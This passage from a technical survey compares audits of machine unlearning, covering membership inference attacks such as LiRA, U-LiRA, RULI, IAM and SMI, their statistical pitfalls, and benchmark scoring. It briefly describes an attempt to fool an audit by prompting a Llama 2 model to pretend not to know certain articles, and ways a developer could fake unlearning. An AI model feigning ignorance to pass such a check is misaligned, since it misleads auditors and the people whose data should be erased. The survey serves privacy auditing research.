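IAM was best on all three by a modest margin. Much of that margin may come from its use of the Gumbel distribution. When Wang and colleagues replaced this with LiRA's logit scores and Gaussians, IAM's AUC on CIFAR-100 was 0.880, almost the same as online LiRA's.

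This was a heavily reduced LiRA. Wang and colleagues later gave the attacks up to 128 shadow models, and IAM with one shadow model still did better. But none of the added models had trained on the forgotten data, so online LiRA still had only one model that had, which is too few to estimate a spread. No attack in the comparison had any models that had trained on the data and then unlearned it, so the results don't show how IAM compares with U-LiRA.

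Wang and colleagues compared IAM with LiRA and RMIA at full strength on ordinary membership inference, using 254 shadow models, half of them trained on each example. On CIFAR-100, IAM's AUC of 0.917 was barely higher than LiRA's and RMIA's. But at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, IAM identified only 6.6% of members, while LiRA identified 10.4% and RMIA 12.0%. IAM therefore suits an auditor who has one or two models and wants an overall measurement, but it is a poor choice for finding the few people who are most exposed.

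To test partial forgetting, Wang and colleagues took models that had never seen the original training data and trained them on it step by step. They saved 20 checkpoints and gave every example at checkpoint i a true score of i/20. On CIFAR-100, the rank correlation with these true scores, where 1 is a perfect ordering, was 0.713 for IAM, 0.637 for online LiRA and 0.405 for RMIA.

This test makes two doubtful assumptions. The first is that every picture is half learned at checkpoint 10, but a model learns easy pictures long before hard ones. The second is that a model gradually learning an example resembles one gradually forgetting it. An unlearning algorithm may change the model's confidence in a different way, especially if it pushes the confidence below the normal level.

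IAM saves a lot of computing because it can work with one shadow model, where RULI uses 90, and needs no unlearning runs on it. An auditor can also reuse that model for later requests and other unlearning methods. Wang and colleagues give no running times, but Sun and colleagues measured 2.9 seconds for IAM's scoring step with eight shadow models and 1.5 seconds for LiRA's. Both times are tiny compared with the 41 minutes they needed to train each shadow model.

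The auditor may not even need to train that one shadow model. Wang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fine-tuned on BBC news articles, using as the shadow an existing model, CroissantLLM, which has 1.3 billion parameters and a different design. IAM had an AUC of 0.936, online LiRA 0.930 and RMIA 0.928. A plain loss threshold reached 0.875, so the articles were already easy to detect.

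They also tried to fool the audit without changing the model's weights, by adding an instruction to the prompt to pretend not to know the articles. IAM gave the articles an average score of 0.90, compared with 0.33 after real retraining, so it correctly detected that nothing had been removed.

### SMI: a statistical test on the whole forget set

Statistical Membership Inference (SMI), which Sun and colleagues propose, trains no shadow models at all. It examines a network's features, the internal numbers that the network computes from a picture, and asks what mixture of retained and never-seen pictures would produce the features of the forget set:

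forgotten ≈ (1 − ρ) × retained + ρ × never seen

The auditor looks for the value of ρ between 0 and 1 that fits best. If ρ is 1, the forgotten pictures look like unseen ones, and if it is 0, they still look like training data.

The basic version of SMI matches the covariances of the features, which describe how they vary together. A more accurate version, SMI-M, first applies a kernel, a function that measures how similar two pictures' features are. It then compares the average of each group in the resulting space. If these averages are μ_f for forgotten, μ_r for retained and μ_n for never-seen pictures, the best fit is

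ρ = ⟨μ_f − μ_r, μ_n − μ_r⟩ / ‖μ_n − μ_r‖²

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. The formula measures how far the forgotten group has moved along the line from retained to never seen. If the averages were single numbers, with retained pictures at 5, never-seen ones at 3 and forgotten ones at 3.5, ρ would be 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

If the forgotten pictures had instead moved to 1, well past the never-seen level, the formula would give 2, and the cutoff would turn this into a perfect score of 1. This weakness is awkward because Sun and colleagues themselves argue against membership attacks on the grounds that forgotten examples can look different from both trained and unseen ones. A mixture of the two groups cannot describe such examples. They concede that the mixture assumption sometimes fails, and report that deliberately forged unlearning produced values of ρ far above 10. An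 auditor should therefore look at the value before applying the cutoff.

The result also describes only the group, so a ρ of 0.75 could mean that the model has completely forgotten three quarters of the pictures and fully retained the rest, or that it has partly forgotten all of them. Sun and colleagues recommend at least 20 forgotten examples per class, and acknowledge that SMI is weaker than membership attacks on a single example. SMI is therefore unsuitable for checking one person's erasure request.

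### What SMI's results show

Sun and colleagues compared the audits in the retraining test in which RULI gave false alarms. Ideally, an audit counts 100% of the removed pictures as never seen.

| Model and data | SMI | SMI-M | LiRA | RULI | IAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 5% removed | 88.9% | 92.4% | 87.8% | 87.9% | 88.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, 5% removed | 79.6% | 89.8% | 86.6% | 83.0% | 89.4% |
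| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100, 5% removed | 81.2% | 92.6% | 87.0% | 73.1% | 63.6% |
| Vision transformer, CINIC-10, 10% removed | 91.4% | 93.6% | 83.5% | 89.8% | 41.0% |

SMI-M came closest to 100% every time, but an audit that labeled every picture as forgotten would have scored 100%. The comparison measures false alarms, not whether SMI-M detects data that a model has retained, which is the main thing an auditor needs to know.

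The gap between LiRA and SMI-M may also come partly from the set-up. A fully retrained model is trained on neither the randomly removed pictures nor the test pictures. Yet LiRA and RULI wrongly labelled about 12% of the removed CIFAR-10 pictures as members, and none of the unseen pictures used for calibration. A difference that large probably doesn't come from the retrained model. It may arise because Sun and colleagues gave the attacks access to the original model, which had trained on the removed pictures but not on the calibration ones. They also didn't compare SMI-M with U-LiRA, and they gave RULI fewer than its usual 90 models.

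SMI-M also depends heavily on the kernel's bandwidth, which determines how close two sets of features must be to count as similar. On the CIFAR-100 model in the second row, the standard bandwidth gave 89.8%, half of it gave 77.7% and a quarter gave 24.4%. An auditor who picked a poor setting could wrongly conclude that a retrained model had forgotten almost nothing. Testing the settings on groups of pictures with a known mixture of retained and unseen data would guard against this.

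To report a range, SMI draws 200 random resamples of the forget set and repeats the calculation on each. The range shows how much the result depends on which pictures are in the set. It cannot reveal a badly chosen kernel or a false mixture assumption.

SMI-M is much faster than LiRA. It took 4.3 seconds, plus 45 seconds to run the pictures through the model, while LiRA would first need about five and a half hours to train just eight shadow models. But SMI needs access to the model's internals, whereas LiRA can work from its outputs.

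### Proof of ignorance, and audits that disagree

*Auditing Machine Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is inspired by "proof of ignorance", the idea that someone can demonstrate that they lack a piece of knowledge. Applied to unlearning, this means showing that the model behaves like one not trained on the data, instead of relying on an attacker to find traces of the data. The audit requires no retrained model for comparison, no large collection of shadow models and no change to the original training, such as planting canaries.

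Ye and colleagues applied the audit to ten unlearning methods on six datasets. They report that methods based on retraining or fine-tuning can unlearn effectively. They also report that methods that deliberately worsen the model's performance on the forget set damage the model without truly unlearning. Methods based on Fisher or Hessian matrices, which help estimate how much each weight matters to the model's performance on particular data, failed in their tests even when they came with a formal certificate. They claim that the audit reliably separates successful from failed unlearning, but not that it outperforms U-LiRA.

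The three audits disagree about which methods work:

| Unlearning method | IAM (retrained model: 0.01) | SMI-M (retrained model: 90%) | Proof of ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.32 | 63% | Can succeed |
| Gradient ascent | 0.59 | – | Fails |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.01 | 33% | Fails |

For IAM, low scores are good and the task was to forget a whole class of CIFAR-100. For SMI-M, high scores are good and the task was to forget a random 5% of CIFAR-100. Fisher forgetting adds noise to the weights to erase the forgotten data.

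The different tasks may partly explain the conflicting findings on Fisher forgetting. A model that has unlearned a whole class should have low confidence on it, and IAM cannot distinguish appropriately low confidence from confidence that is far too low.

The disagreement over fine-tuning is more important because fine-tuning is so common. Sarmasarkar and colleagues found large lower bounds on ε for fine-tuning on the retain set, so their attack could distinguish the fine-tuned models from the reference models. RULI also detected fine-tuned models well. A successful attack is stronger evidence than a passed audit, so Ye and colleagues' result is no reason to trust fine-tuning in general. Longer or more aggressive fine-tuning might still pass both kinds of test.

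Ye and colleagues add that these methods can work even when the target data remain in the original dataset. If that means a model can pass the audit while still being trained on the data, the audit doesn't measure unlearning as usually defined.

### What the earlier model adds

According to Sun and colleagues, Chen and colleagues first showed in 2021 that comparing a model's outputs before and after unlearning can reveal which examples unlearning was meant to remove. Their attack, UnLeak, trains one classifier on the differences between paired shadow models from before and after unlearning.

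Comparing the old and new models is powerful because each example serves as its own reference point. Suppose that models recognise a picture of a ship with 95% confidence even if they never saw it. After perfect unlearning, the confidence is 95% whether the picture was forgotten or never in the data, so an attacker with only the new model can't tell which. But if the old model gave it 99%, the drop to 95% suggests that it was removed, because the confidence for a picture that was never in the data would have stayed near 95%. An attacker can therefore look for a drop in confidence on both easy and hard pictures, without first training many models to learn what is normal for each one.

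In Wang and colleagues' main test, access to the original model raised LiRA's AUC on CIFAR-100 from 0.777 to 0.879. It raised IAM's AUC much less, from 0.904 for an offline version to 0.909 for the full version. The offline version replaces the original model's response with the shadow models' average response on their own training data.

The old model cannot replace every shadow model, however. It shows the confidence on an example before unlearning, but an auditor also needs to know what the confidence would be if the model had never seen the example. A drop from 99% to 96% is complete forgetting if models that never saw the picture give it 96%, but only a small part of the required drop if they give it 40%. A metric that uses only the old and unlearned models cannot distinguish these cases, so IAM keeps one shadow model that never saw the data.

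It also means that UnLeak's success doesn't indicate failed unlearning. In Sun and colleagues' tests, UnLeak classified only 4.7% of the pictures removed from one retrained ResNet-50 as non-members. A low rate is expected here, because an attack designed to detect deletions should react to removed pictures even after a perfect deletion.

Several later audits build on the same comparison. *TAPE* (2025) uses differences between the two models' outputs to check whether the data has been removed and to estimate how much information about it unlearning erased. It involves only the unlearning process, so nobody has to plant data beforehand. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes two related methods. EMU trains models to reconstruct attributes of the deleted data from simulated model differences, while TruVRF uses the model's internals to measure its sensitivity to the data.

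### The Dual-View attack on retained data

*Dual-View Inference Attack* uses both models to find people whose data is still in the training set. It relies on an asymmetry. After unlearning, a model stays confident about retained pictures because it has memorised them, while its confidence in unseen pictures shifts more. The attack measures the change in confidence in the right label,

Δ = confidence after − confidence before

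and stretches it with log((1 + Δ) / (1 − Δ)) so that a Gaussian fits better. It then fits one Gaussian to the changes for retained examples and another to those for unseen ones, and answers "retained" if the first curve is higher at the target's value.

The paper describes the attack as working without auxiliary models, but its algorithm trains shadow models and runs unlearning on them to obtain the two curves. Because the attack pools all the examples, K pairs of models take K trainings and K unlearning runs, however many examples the attacker wants to test. As is usual for a population attack, an easy unseen picture that both models recognise with 99% confidence looks retained, because the confidence hardly changes.

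The paper also offers a theorem that two models reveal more about membership than one if and only if unlearning changes members and non-members differently. The theorem is too strong as stated. If unlearning halved every confidence, members' confidences would fall more than non-members' because they start higher, but an attacker could calculate the second model's outputs from the first's and would learn nothing new. The weaker claim that a second model *can* reveal more is sound, but it doesn't establish that the attack is stronger than U-LiRA, which in any case mainly targets forgotten data.

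### Who can compare the two models

An auditor inside the company can usually get both models, the training data and the list of deletion requests. They can keep a copy of the old model during the audit and delete it afterwards. Comparing the two models takes them only a few extra queries.

A before-and-after attack needs answers from both the old and new models about the same example. Outside attackers often can't run one, because they would need to have queried the old model and saved its answer before the company replaced it. The exceptions are people who timed their own deletion request and anyone who kept a copy of published weights. A high score from this attack therefore overstates the risk from a stranger who sees only the current model.

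*Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) considers a model owner and an independent auditor who distrust each other. A dishonest owner can falsify evidence to avoid unlearning anything, while a curious auditor can infer sensitive facts about the training data even with limited access. Giving the auditor both the original and unlearned models saves computing, but also lets the auditor run attacks like UnLeak and Dual-View.

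## How reliable the scores of strong attacks are

The CIFAR-10 audit with U-LiRA took about as much computing as 1,640 retrainings for each unlearning method. Its scores still depend on the shape of the curves it fits and on randomness in each training run, and both can mislead an auditor. Two studies from 2026 found further problems with LiRA on models that had not been unlearned.

### Scores that do not follow a bell curve

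U-LiRA summarizes the scores of models that unlearned an example by their average and standard deviation, so it can't distinguish these models from ones that never saw the example if both groups have the same two values. Suppose models that never saw a picture score 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An unlearning method removes too little of the picture's influence in half of its runs and too much in the other half. Its scores cluster around 1.48 and 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.14 within each cluster. Together, they also have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so U-LiRA fits the same curve to both groups and can only guess which group a model belongs to. An attacker who knew the true distribution of the scores would answer "unlearned" when a score was near either cluster and be right 73% of the time.

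Hayes and colleagues constructed a similar toy case in their 2024 paper. U-LiRA was about 58% accurate with Gaussians and nearly 80% accurate with a kernel density estimate, which RULI also uses. They also found a real example among the pictures unlearned in their CIFAR-10 experiment, one whose scores were skewed, with a long tail. With Gaussians, the accuracy on this picture was 50.1%, so an auditor who used only Gaussians would have concluded that the models retained nothing about it. Changing the fit raised the accuracy to 55.6%.

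An unlearning method could pass U-LiRA for this reason alone. Hayes and colleagues point out that anyone can make a model's outputs form two clusters without retraining it. For instance, a developer could leave the weights unchanged and set the model's confidence in each forgotten picture to one of two levels, chosen at random for each model. The same thing could happen by accident if a developer tuned a method until the average and spread of its scores matched those of retrained models. Plotting the scores for a sample of pictures would reveal the problem.

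Hayes and colleagues don't report how often unlearning distorts the scores this badly. On ordinary models the bell curve usually fits well. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) checked this with 254 shadow models, which gave 127 scores for each curve, and found that most of the curves it plotted matched the scores. When it sorted the examples into three equal groups by how closely their scores followed a bell curve, its attack got gradually worse from the best-fitting group to the worst-fitting but did not collapse.

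If the scores follow a bell curve and the auditor has only a few, a Gaussian makes better use of them than a kernel density estimate. A kernel density estimate is also flexible enough to fit accidental patterns, which can make an attack look too successful when the auditor evaluates it on the same scores. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on an unlearning competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested a safer design in which the auditor chooses the attack on one set of scores and evaluates it on another. Choosing the attack alone used 1,024 scores each from retrained and unlearned models. The number of scores in the second set affected the results, though not severely, and did not change the order of the unlearning methods.

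### Answers that change from run to run

Even when the curves fit well, the attack can produce different results for the same picture in different models. Hayes and colleagues tested this with SCRUB. For each of the 5,000 dog pictures, they made 100 target models that had unlearned it and 100 that had never trained on it. The models in each group differed only in the order in which they processed their data.

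One picture should have been easy to classify because its two curves were far apart. U-LiRA's average probability that the picture had been in the training data was above 0.9 for models that had unlearned it and close to zero for models never trained on it. Yet U-LiRA misclassified 10 of the 100 models that had unlearned the picture as never trained on it, and gave a probability below 0.6 for 20 of the 100. (These figures are barely consistent, since they limit the average to at most 0.91.) It made similar mistakes on models never trained on the picture. Most of the 5,000 pictures had an average probability above 0.5, but for many of them the probability varied widely between models.

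This matters to someone who wants to know whether one photograph was ever in a released model's training data. Suppose the attack is wrong for 10% of the photographs that were in the data and 10% of those that were not. If only one candidate photograph in ten was ever in the data, the answer "forgotten" is right half of the time.

An auditor inside the company already knows that the photograph was in the forget set and wants to know whether unlearning removed its influence. The answer "never seen" means only that this model's confidence in the photograph looks normal. The method may still not work on that photograph, because the attack gave the same answer after a tenth of SCRUB's runs for a picture that SCRUB usually left easy to identify. The person may be safe from an attacker who has only that one score, but the next version of the model could expose them. A better-supported statement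 would be that the attack identifies the photograph after, say, 90% of unlearning runs. To estimate this share, the auditor could run unlearning several times on the same original model, with the data in a different order each time.

Language models show the same instability before any unlearning. *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025), a later version of the study that ran LiRA on pre-training data, reports that many decisions about single texts are statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip, even when the attack as a whole does better than guessing. For each of about 16.8 million texts, an appendix estimates how often the attack recognised the text in the models that had trained on it, on average 64 models per text. These rates varied by more than 15% even among texts from the same training step.

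### LiRA on well-trained models

The CIFAR-10 models in the U-LiRA audit reached only 73% accuracy on new pictures. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues tested how much LiRA's success depends on such overfitting. They released the paper as a preprint in March 2026 and later published it in *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*.

The experiments used four datasets and 256 shadow models for each way of training, and each model took a turn as the target. The baseline followed the original LiRA experiments, including some data augmentation. A second group of models had more protection against overfitting, such as stronger augmentation and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. A third group used transfer learning, in which a model already trained on a large image collection is fine-tuned on the new data. The table gives the results for online LiRA.

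| Dataset and training | Test accuracy | Test loss ÷ training loss | TPR at 0.1% FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% | 0.765 |
| CIFAR-10, less overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 0.658 |
| CIFAR-10, transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% | 0.566 |
| CIFAR-100, baseline | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-100, less overfitting | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% | 0.753 |
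| CIFAR-100, transfer learning | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% | 0.678 |

On CIFAR-10, better training made the models slightly more accurate and cut the share of members that LiRA identified by almost three quarters. Transfer learning cut it by 95%. Leakage also fell on CIFAR-100, but LiRA still did clearly better than guessing. Offline LiRA weakened more. On the CIFAR-10 models with less overfitting, its AUC was 0.493, below the 0.562 of an attack that uses a single threshold for all pictures, although offline LiRA still found more members than that attack at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

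Across 41 training configurations, the ratio of test loss to training loss had a rank correlation of 0.78 with LiRA's true-positive rate. An auditor can calculate this ratio for the original model without training anything, and a high ratio suggests that there may be a large leak for unlearning to remove.

Jebreel and colleagues also dropped an assumption that favours the attacker. Researchers usually set the threshold for a low false-positive rate using the target's own scores and membership labels, which an outsider doesn't have. Jebreel and colleagues took the threshold from the other shadow models and aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. On the CIFAR-10 models with less overfitting, the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied greatly. The table shows what share of the attacker's accusations were correct with these thresholds.

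| CIFAR-10 models | 1 candidate in 10 is a member | 1 candidate in 100 is a member |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Less overfitting | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Transfer learning | 70.8% | 49.1% |

Using one standard deviation for all pictures, instead of estimating one for each, raised the 90.9% to 96.7%. Carlini and colleagues had recommended this for attackers with few shadow models, but here it helped even with 256.

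This evidence supports the suspicion that overfitting enlarged the leaks in the CIFAR-10 audits, but it doesn't show how U-LiRA would perform on well-trained models after unlearning.

### Lists of vulnerable pictures

LiRA also flagged different pictures as vulnerable each time it was run. Jebreel and colleagues repeated the whole attack 12 times on CIFAR-10 models with less overfitting, changing only the random seeds. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, two runs together flagged 2,142 pictures on average, and 954 of these were flagged by both. All 12 runs together flagged 4,833 pictures, but only 367 (7.6%) were flagged by every run.

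The underlying ranking was more consistent across runs. Pairs of runs ranked all 50,000 pictures in a similar order (average correlation 0.83), and most pictures that dropped out of the top 1% fell only a little below it. If the auditor takes the top 2.24% of each ranking instead of using a threshold, 368 pictures are on all 12 lists, about as many as before, but only 2,280 are on at least one.

RULI uses an ordinary LiRA run to find its vulnerable targets, so two auditors could test partly different sets of targets. A longer list reduces the problem. Two runs agreed on 66% of the pictures in the top 1%, but 83% of those in the top 10%.

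### False-positive rates that differ between examples

Reliably estimating a false-positive rate for a single example takes about 1,000 target models if the rate is 1%, and about 10,000 if it is 0.1%. Researchers therefore usually pool the scores of many examples and apply one threshold to all of them. *On Reliability of Efficient Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting false-positive rate is an average, and that the rates for single examples can be very different from it.

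Suppose models that never trained on either of two pictures score 1 on each, on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Models that trained on the first picture average 2 on it, and models that trained on the second average 1.25 on it. The attacker says a picture was in the training data whenever the likelihood ratio is above 8.2, which gives an average false-positive rate of 1% across the two pictures.

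| | First picture | Second picture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR with one threshold | 2% | almost 0% | 1% |
| TPR with one threshold | 48% | almost 0% | 24% |
| TPR with a 1% FPR for each picture | 37% | 3% | 20% |

With a single threshold, nearly all of the permitted errors fall on the picture that is easier to identify, so its owner is wrongly accused twice as often as the reported rate implies. The attack also looks stronger than it would if the error rate were held to 1% for everyone.

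Jälkö and colleagues correct this by rescaling the scores before pooling them. For each example, they subtract the average never-seen score and divide by the never-seen standard deviation. If training on the example lowers its score, they also reverse the sign. One threshold then gives every example the same false-positive rate, as long as the never-seen scores follow a bell curve. If an example's seen and never-seen scores have different standard deviations, the rescaled test is weaker than the likelihood ratio, so its result is a lower bound on the average risk.

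They tested the correction on TabPFN, a model for tabular data, using census and credit records. Ordinary pooling consistently overestimated the average risk. Even with 4,096 models, it left a noticeable share of records with a false-positive rate above the target. Setting the threshold from a theoretical bell curve instead of the observed scores also inflated the results, especially with 512 models or fewer.

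This problem doesn't affect U-LiRA's main accuracy figures, because they don't depend on a chosen false-positive rate. RULI pools many targets to compute its true-positive rates at a 1% false-positive rate, so those rates may be somewhat too high.

### Shadow models that share their data

Reusing one set of shadow models for every example makes LiRA affordable, but it also introduces a bias. The models train on random parts of the same dataset, so they share much of their data and their scores vary less than those of models trained on separate data. Jälkö and colleagues give an approximate formula:

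measured variance ≈ variance with separate data × (1 − N / N₊)

N is the number of examples each model trains on, and N₊ is the size of the whole pool. When each model trains on half of the pool, as in the U-LiRA audit, the variance is halved and the standard deviation falls to 71% of its correct value. In the LiRA worked example, where the averages are 2 and 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, this would raise the AUC from 0.92 to 0.98.

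The bias appeared in experiments with 2,048 models for each pool size. Each model was trained on 1,000 census records or 1,000 medical images, and LiRA's estimated success rose as the training set made up a larger share of the pool. Dividing the measured variance by (1 − N / N₊) largely corrected the estimates for the images. It overcorrected those for the census records, because part of the variance doesn't depend on how much data the models share. Estimating that part separately gives a more precise correction, but requires shadow models from two pools of different sizes.

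Whether the smaller variance is an error depends on what the auditor wants to know. The smaller variance overstates what an outsider could learn with only similar data from the same source, but it may be appropriate for a company auditing its own dataset, where everything except the forgotten example is fixed. Only the targets change between RULI's shadow models, so they share even more of their data than U-LiRA's do, and RULI's results come closer to answering the company's question.

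### What more computing would fix

More shadow models reduce the random error in the curves, but most of these problems have other causes.

| Problem | Would more shadow models fix it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that do not follow a bell curve | Not while the attacker fits Gaussians | A kernel density estimate, which improves with more models |
| Answers that change between runs | No | Repeated unlearning runs, to measure how often the answer changes |
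| Overfitted target models | No | Better training of both target and shadow models |
| Unstable lists of vulnerable examples | Partly, by repeating the whole attack | Rankings and longer lists |
| Uneven false-positive rates | Not with ordinary pooling | Rescaled scores, or thousands of target models |
| Shared training data | Not if they come from the same pool | A larger pool or a corrected variance |

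Jebreel and colleagues needed about 29 hours to train 256 models on CIFAR-10, so repeating the attack 12 times would take about two weeks on the same equipment. Rescaling the scores and applying the simple variance correction require no extra training.

The U-LiRA audit used 5,120 target models, but they came from only 128 training runs, so they are not enough to measure a 1% false-positive rate reliably for a single dog picture.

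## Whether simple attacks rank unlearning methods correctly

The simple attack found much smaller leaks than U-LiRA did in the same CIFAR-10 models, so it is a poor measure of how much an unlearning method leaks. It might still rank methods correctly from least to most leaky. If it underestimated every leak by the same proportion, a developer could use it to choose between methods and avoid thousands of unlearning runs.

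A simple attack can rank unlearning methods wrongly when they fail in different ways. Suppose models' scores on an unseen picture vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average score varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 1. Method A leaves every forgotten picture's score 0.25 above the average that picture would get from models that never trained on it. Method B leaves half of the forgotten pictures' scores 1 above that average and half 1 below it. The simple attack uses one cutoff for all pictures, halfway between the average forgotten score and the average unseen score.

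| | Accuracy of the simple attack | Accuracy with a separate test for each picture |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 54% | 60% |
| Method B | 50% | 84% |

The simple attack ranks B first because B's errors cancel out in the average. A developer who tunes a method until the forgotten pictures look normal on average could easily produce one like B.

### Evidence that the order is similar

Hayes and colleagues found that the simple attack and U-LiRA put seven unlearning methods in a similar order on CIFAR-10.

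In *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients*, Dine, Furon and Faure (2025) propose an add-on for existing unlearning methods that updates a weight only if the same change would help the model forget and keep it accurate. They tested it in 360 configurations, using simple attacks. They argue that a method that does better than another under U-LiRA generally does better under simpler attacks too, and that they only need to show an improvement over the same method without the add-on. Doing 10,240 unlearning runs for each configuration would have required about 3.7 million runs in total.

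The argument about compute is persuasive, but simple and strong attacks may not agree on how to rank similar methods. The methods in the CIFAR-10 audit differed greatly, and an attack that can distinguish CF-k from SCRUB may not be able to distinguish SCRUB from a slightly modified version.

The models in that audit also leaked heavily before unlearning. The simple attack was more than 78% accurate on them, and guessing is 50% accurate, so the attack's accuracy could vary by about 28 percentage points across unlearning methods. On a model where the attack starts at 55%, it could vary by only about five points.

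The ranking can also depend on the choice of score. Dine and colleagues describe a common one, the share of the forget set that an attack labels as training data, and treat lower values as better. A method that pushes the losses on forgotten examples far too high would do very well on this score, even though U-LiRA could easily recognise those examples. Dine and colleagues also use two measures that compare the unlearned model with a retrained one, which helps guard against this problem.

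### Evidence that the order can differ

In one of Kurmanji and colleagues' two experiments, EU-k did much better than NegGrad+ against the simple attack, but in the other it did worse against LiRA. The experiments also used different models and forget sets, so the change of attack may not fully explain the reversal. Grimes and colleagues similarly warn that success against the simple attack may not carry over to stronger ones.

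A rank correlation would directly measure how closely the rankings from simple and per-example attacks agree. Two broad comparisons of unlearning methods, *Deep Unlearn* and *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, do not report one.

We can calculate a rough correlation between the two attacks' rankings from the accuracies that Xiao and colleagues reported for RULI and for a weaker likelihood-ratio attack that ignores unlearning. For the six inexact methods in the earlier table, the correlation is about −0.7, where −1 would be a complete reversal. Gradient ascent and SalUn ranked as the two safest methods under the weaker attack but the two least safe under RULI.

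This result is weak evidence about simple attacks. With six methods, a correlation that far from zero would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The weaker attack's accuracies differed by only 2.1 percentage points across methods, so its ranking may be mostly noise. It was also not a one-cutoff attack. The result does show that an attack based on the wrong signs can favour the methods that change a model most.

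### The Deep Unlearn benchmark

*Deep Unlearn* compares 18 inexact unlearning methods on nine combinations of dataset and network, drawn from five image datasets and two kinds of network. It runs each method on ten separately trained models to unlearn a random 10% of the training data. Its simple attack is a logistic regression on losses.

For each combination, the benchmark sorts the methods into best, average and worst groups, then ranks them by how often they are in the best group. MSG and CT were in the best group all nine times. MSG resets the weights with the smallest gradients and then fine-tunes the model, and CT transposes the weights in the convolutional layers.

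The simple attack's accuracy differed much less between methods than this ranking suggests. The table shows its accuracy on the ResNet-18 models and includes only methods that produced usable models.

| Image collection | Original model | Range across methods | Methods within 2 points of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 51% | 50–51% | 14 of 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 55% | 48–55% | 13 of 15 |
| FashionMNIST | 56% | 49–56% | 13 of 15 |
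| UTKFace | 69% | 50–69% | 13 of 17 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73% | 48–63% | 12 of 15 |

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack barely worked even before unlearning, so its scores there are almost useless for comparing methods. The grouping still sorts the methods and adds the result to their totals. On the other datasets, the attack mainly identified a few clear failures, such as CF-k, against which it was 63% accurate on CIFAR-100 and 65% on UTKFace. It is therefore useful for rejecting bad methods but not much help in ranking the dozen or so that remain.

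The benchmark's researchers also ran U-LiRA on the methods that had done best, using ResNet models and CIFAR-10. They conclude that MSG and CT resist it, so the same methods come out on top under both attacks. But on CIFAR-10 alone, the simple attack did not show MSG and CT to be better than fine-tuning or SCRUB. It was 51% accurate against MSG and 50% against the other three. The match between the two attacks depends on adding up results from all nine combinations.

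Fine-tuning was also one of three strong candidates tested with U-LiRA, but the conclusion does not list it among the methods that resisted the attack.

We can't fully compare the two attacks' rankings, because the researchers did not run U-LiRA on the methods that had done badly against the simple attack. If the simple attack had wrongly rejected a good method, the experiment would not have shown it. The researchers also trained the U-LiRA models for 91 epochs instead of the 182 used for the other CIFAR-10 models, which saved computation but meant that the two attacks were not tested on the same models.

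The methods that resisted both attacks lost some accuracy. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 83% for MSG and 81% for CT, compared with 87% after retraining. On CIFAR-100, the simple attack scored exactly 50% against MSG, but the model's test accuracy was only 38%, compared with 55% after retraining.

The simple attack is even less suited to ranking pictures than to ranking methods. In a test on ten retrained CIFAR-100 models, it labelled about 10% of the removed pictures as forgotten on all ten. Coin flips would do this to 0.1% of the pictures. None of the models had trained on the removed pictures, so the attack was probably responding to how difficult the pictures were.

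### Scoring the NeurIPS competition

In Google Research's *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge*, the organisers complained that researchers used such inconsistent metrics that nobody could compare their methods directly. Their competition, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, gave every entry the same test. Entrants had to make a model that estimates people's ages from photographs forget some of those people. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* describes how the organisers scored the entries:

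1. They trained one original model on all the photographs and 512 retrained models without the forget set.
2. They ran the entry 512 times, always starting from the same original model.
3. For each forgotten photograph, they recorded the logit score from all 512 unlearned and all 512 retrained models.
4. They tried many rules for telling the two groups of scores apart. Some rules used one cutoff. Others used two, and assigned every score between them to the group with the more sharply peaked distribution.
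5. For each rule, they measured a, the share of retrained models it mistook for unlearned ones, and b, the share of unlearned models it mistook for retrained ones. They then calculated

ε = the larger of ln((1 − δ − a) / b) and ln((1 − δ − b) / a)

6. They kept the largest ε for each photograph, converted it into points, and averaged the points over the forget set.

This ε plays the same role as in certified unlearning, but it is an estimate for one photograph and comes with no guarantee. Suppose a rule misclassifies 5% of the retrained models and 40% of the unlearned ones, and δ is zero. The two logarithms are 0.87 and 2.48, and ε is the larger. The points halve with each 0.5 increase in ε, so this photograph gets a sixteenth of the points it would get with an ε below 0.5.

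With 512 models in each group, the smallest nonzero error rate is 1 in 512, so ε can't exceed about 6.2 unless a rule separates the groups perfectly. In that case, the organisers set ε to infinity. If only one of the two error rates was zero, they discarded the rule because they assumed they had too few models to measure that rate.

The final score is the average multiplied by the unlearned models' accuracy relative to the retrained models' on the retain set, and again by their relative accuracy on the test set, so a method that lowers the model's accuracy gets a lower score.

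The test is a per-example attack, but it collects scores much more efficiently than U-LiRA. Every run unlearns the same photographs, so 512 runs give 512 scores for each one after unlearning. In the CIFAR-10 audit, 5,120 runs on the shadow models gave about 205 such scores for each dog image. However, the test's result applies to only one forget set. The organisers therefore rescored the entries on a new random split for the final ranking.

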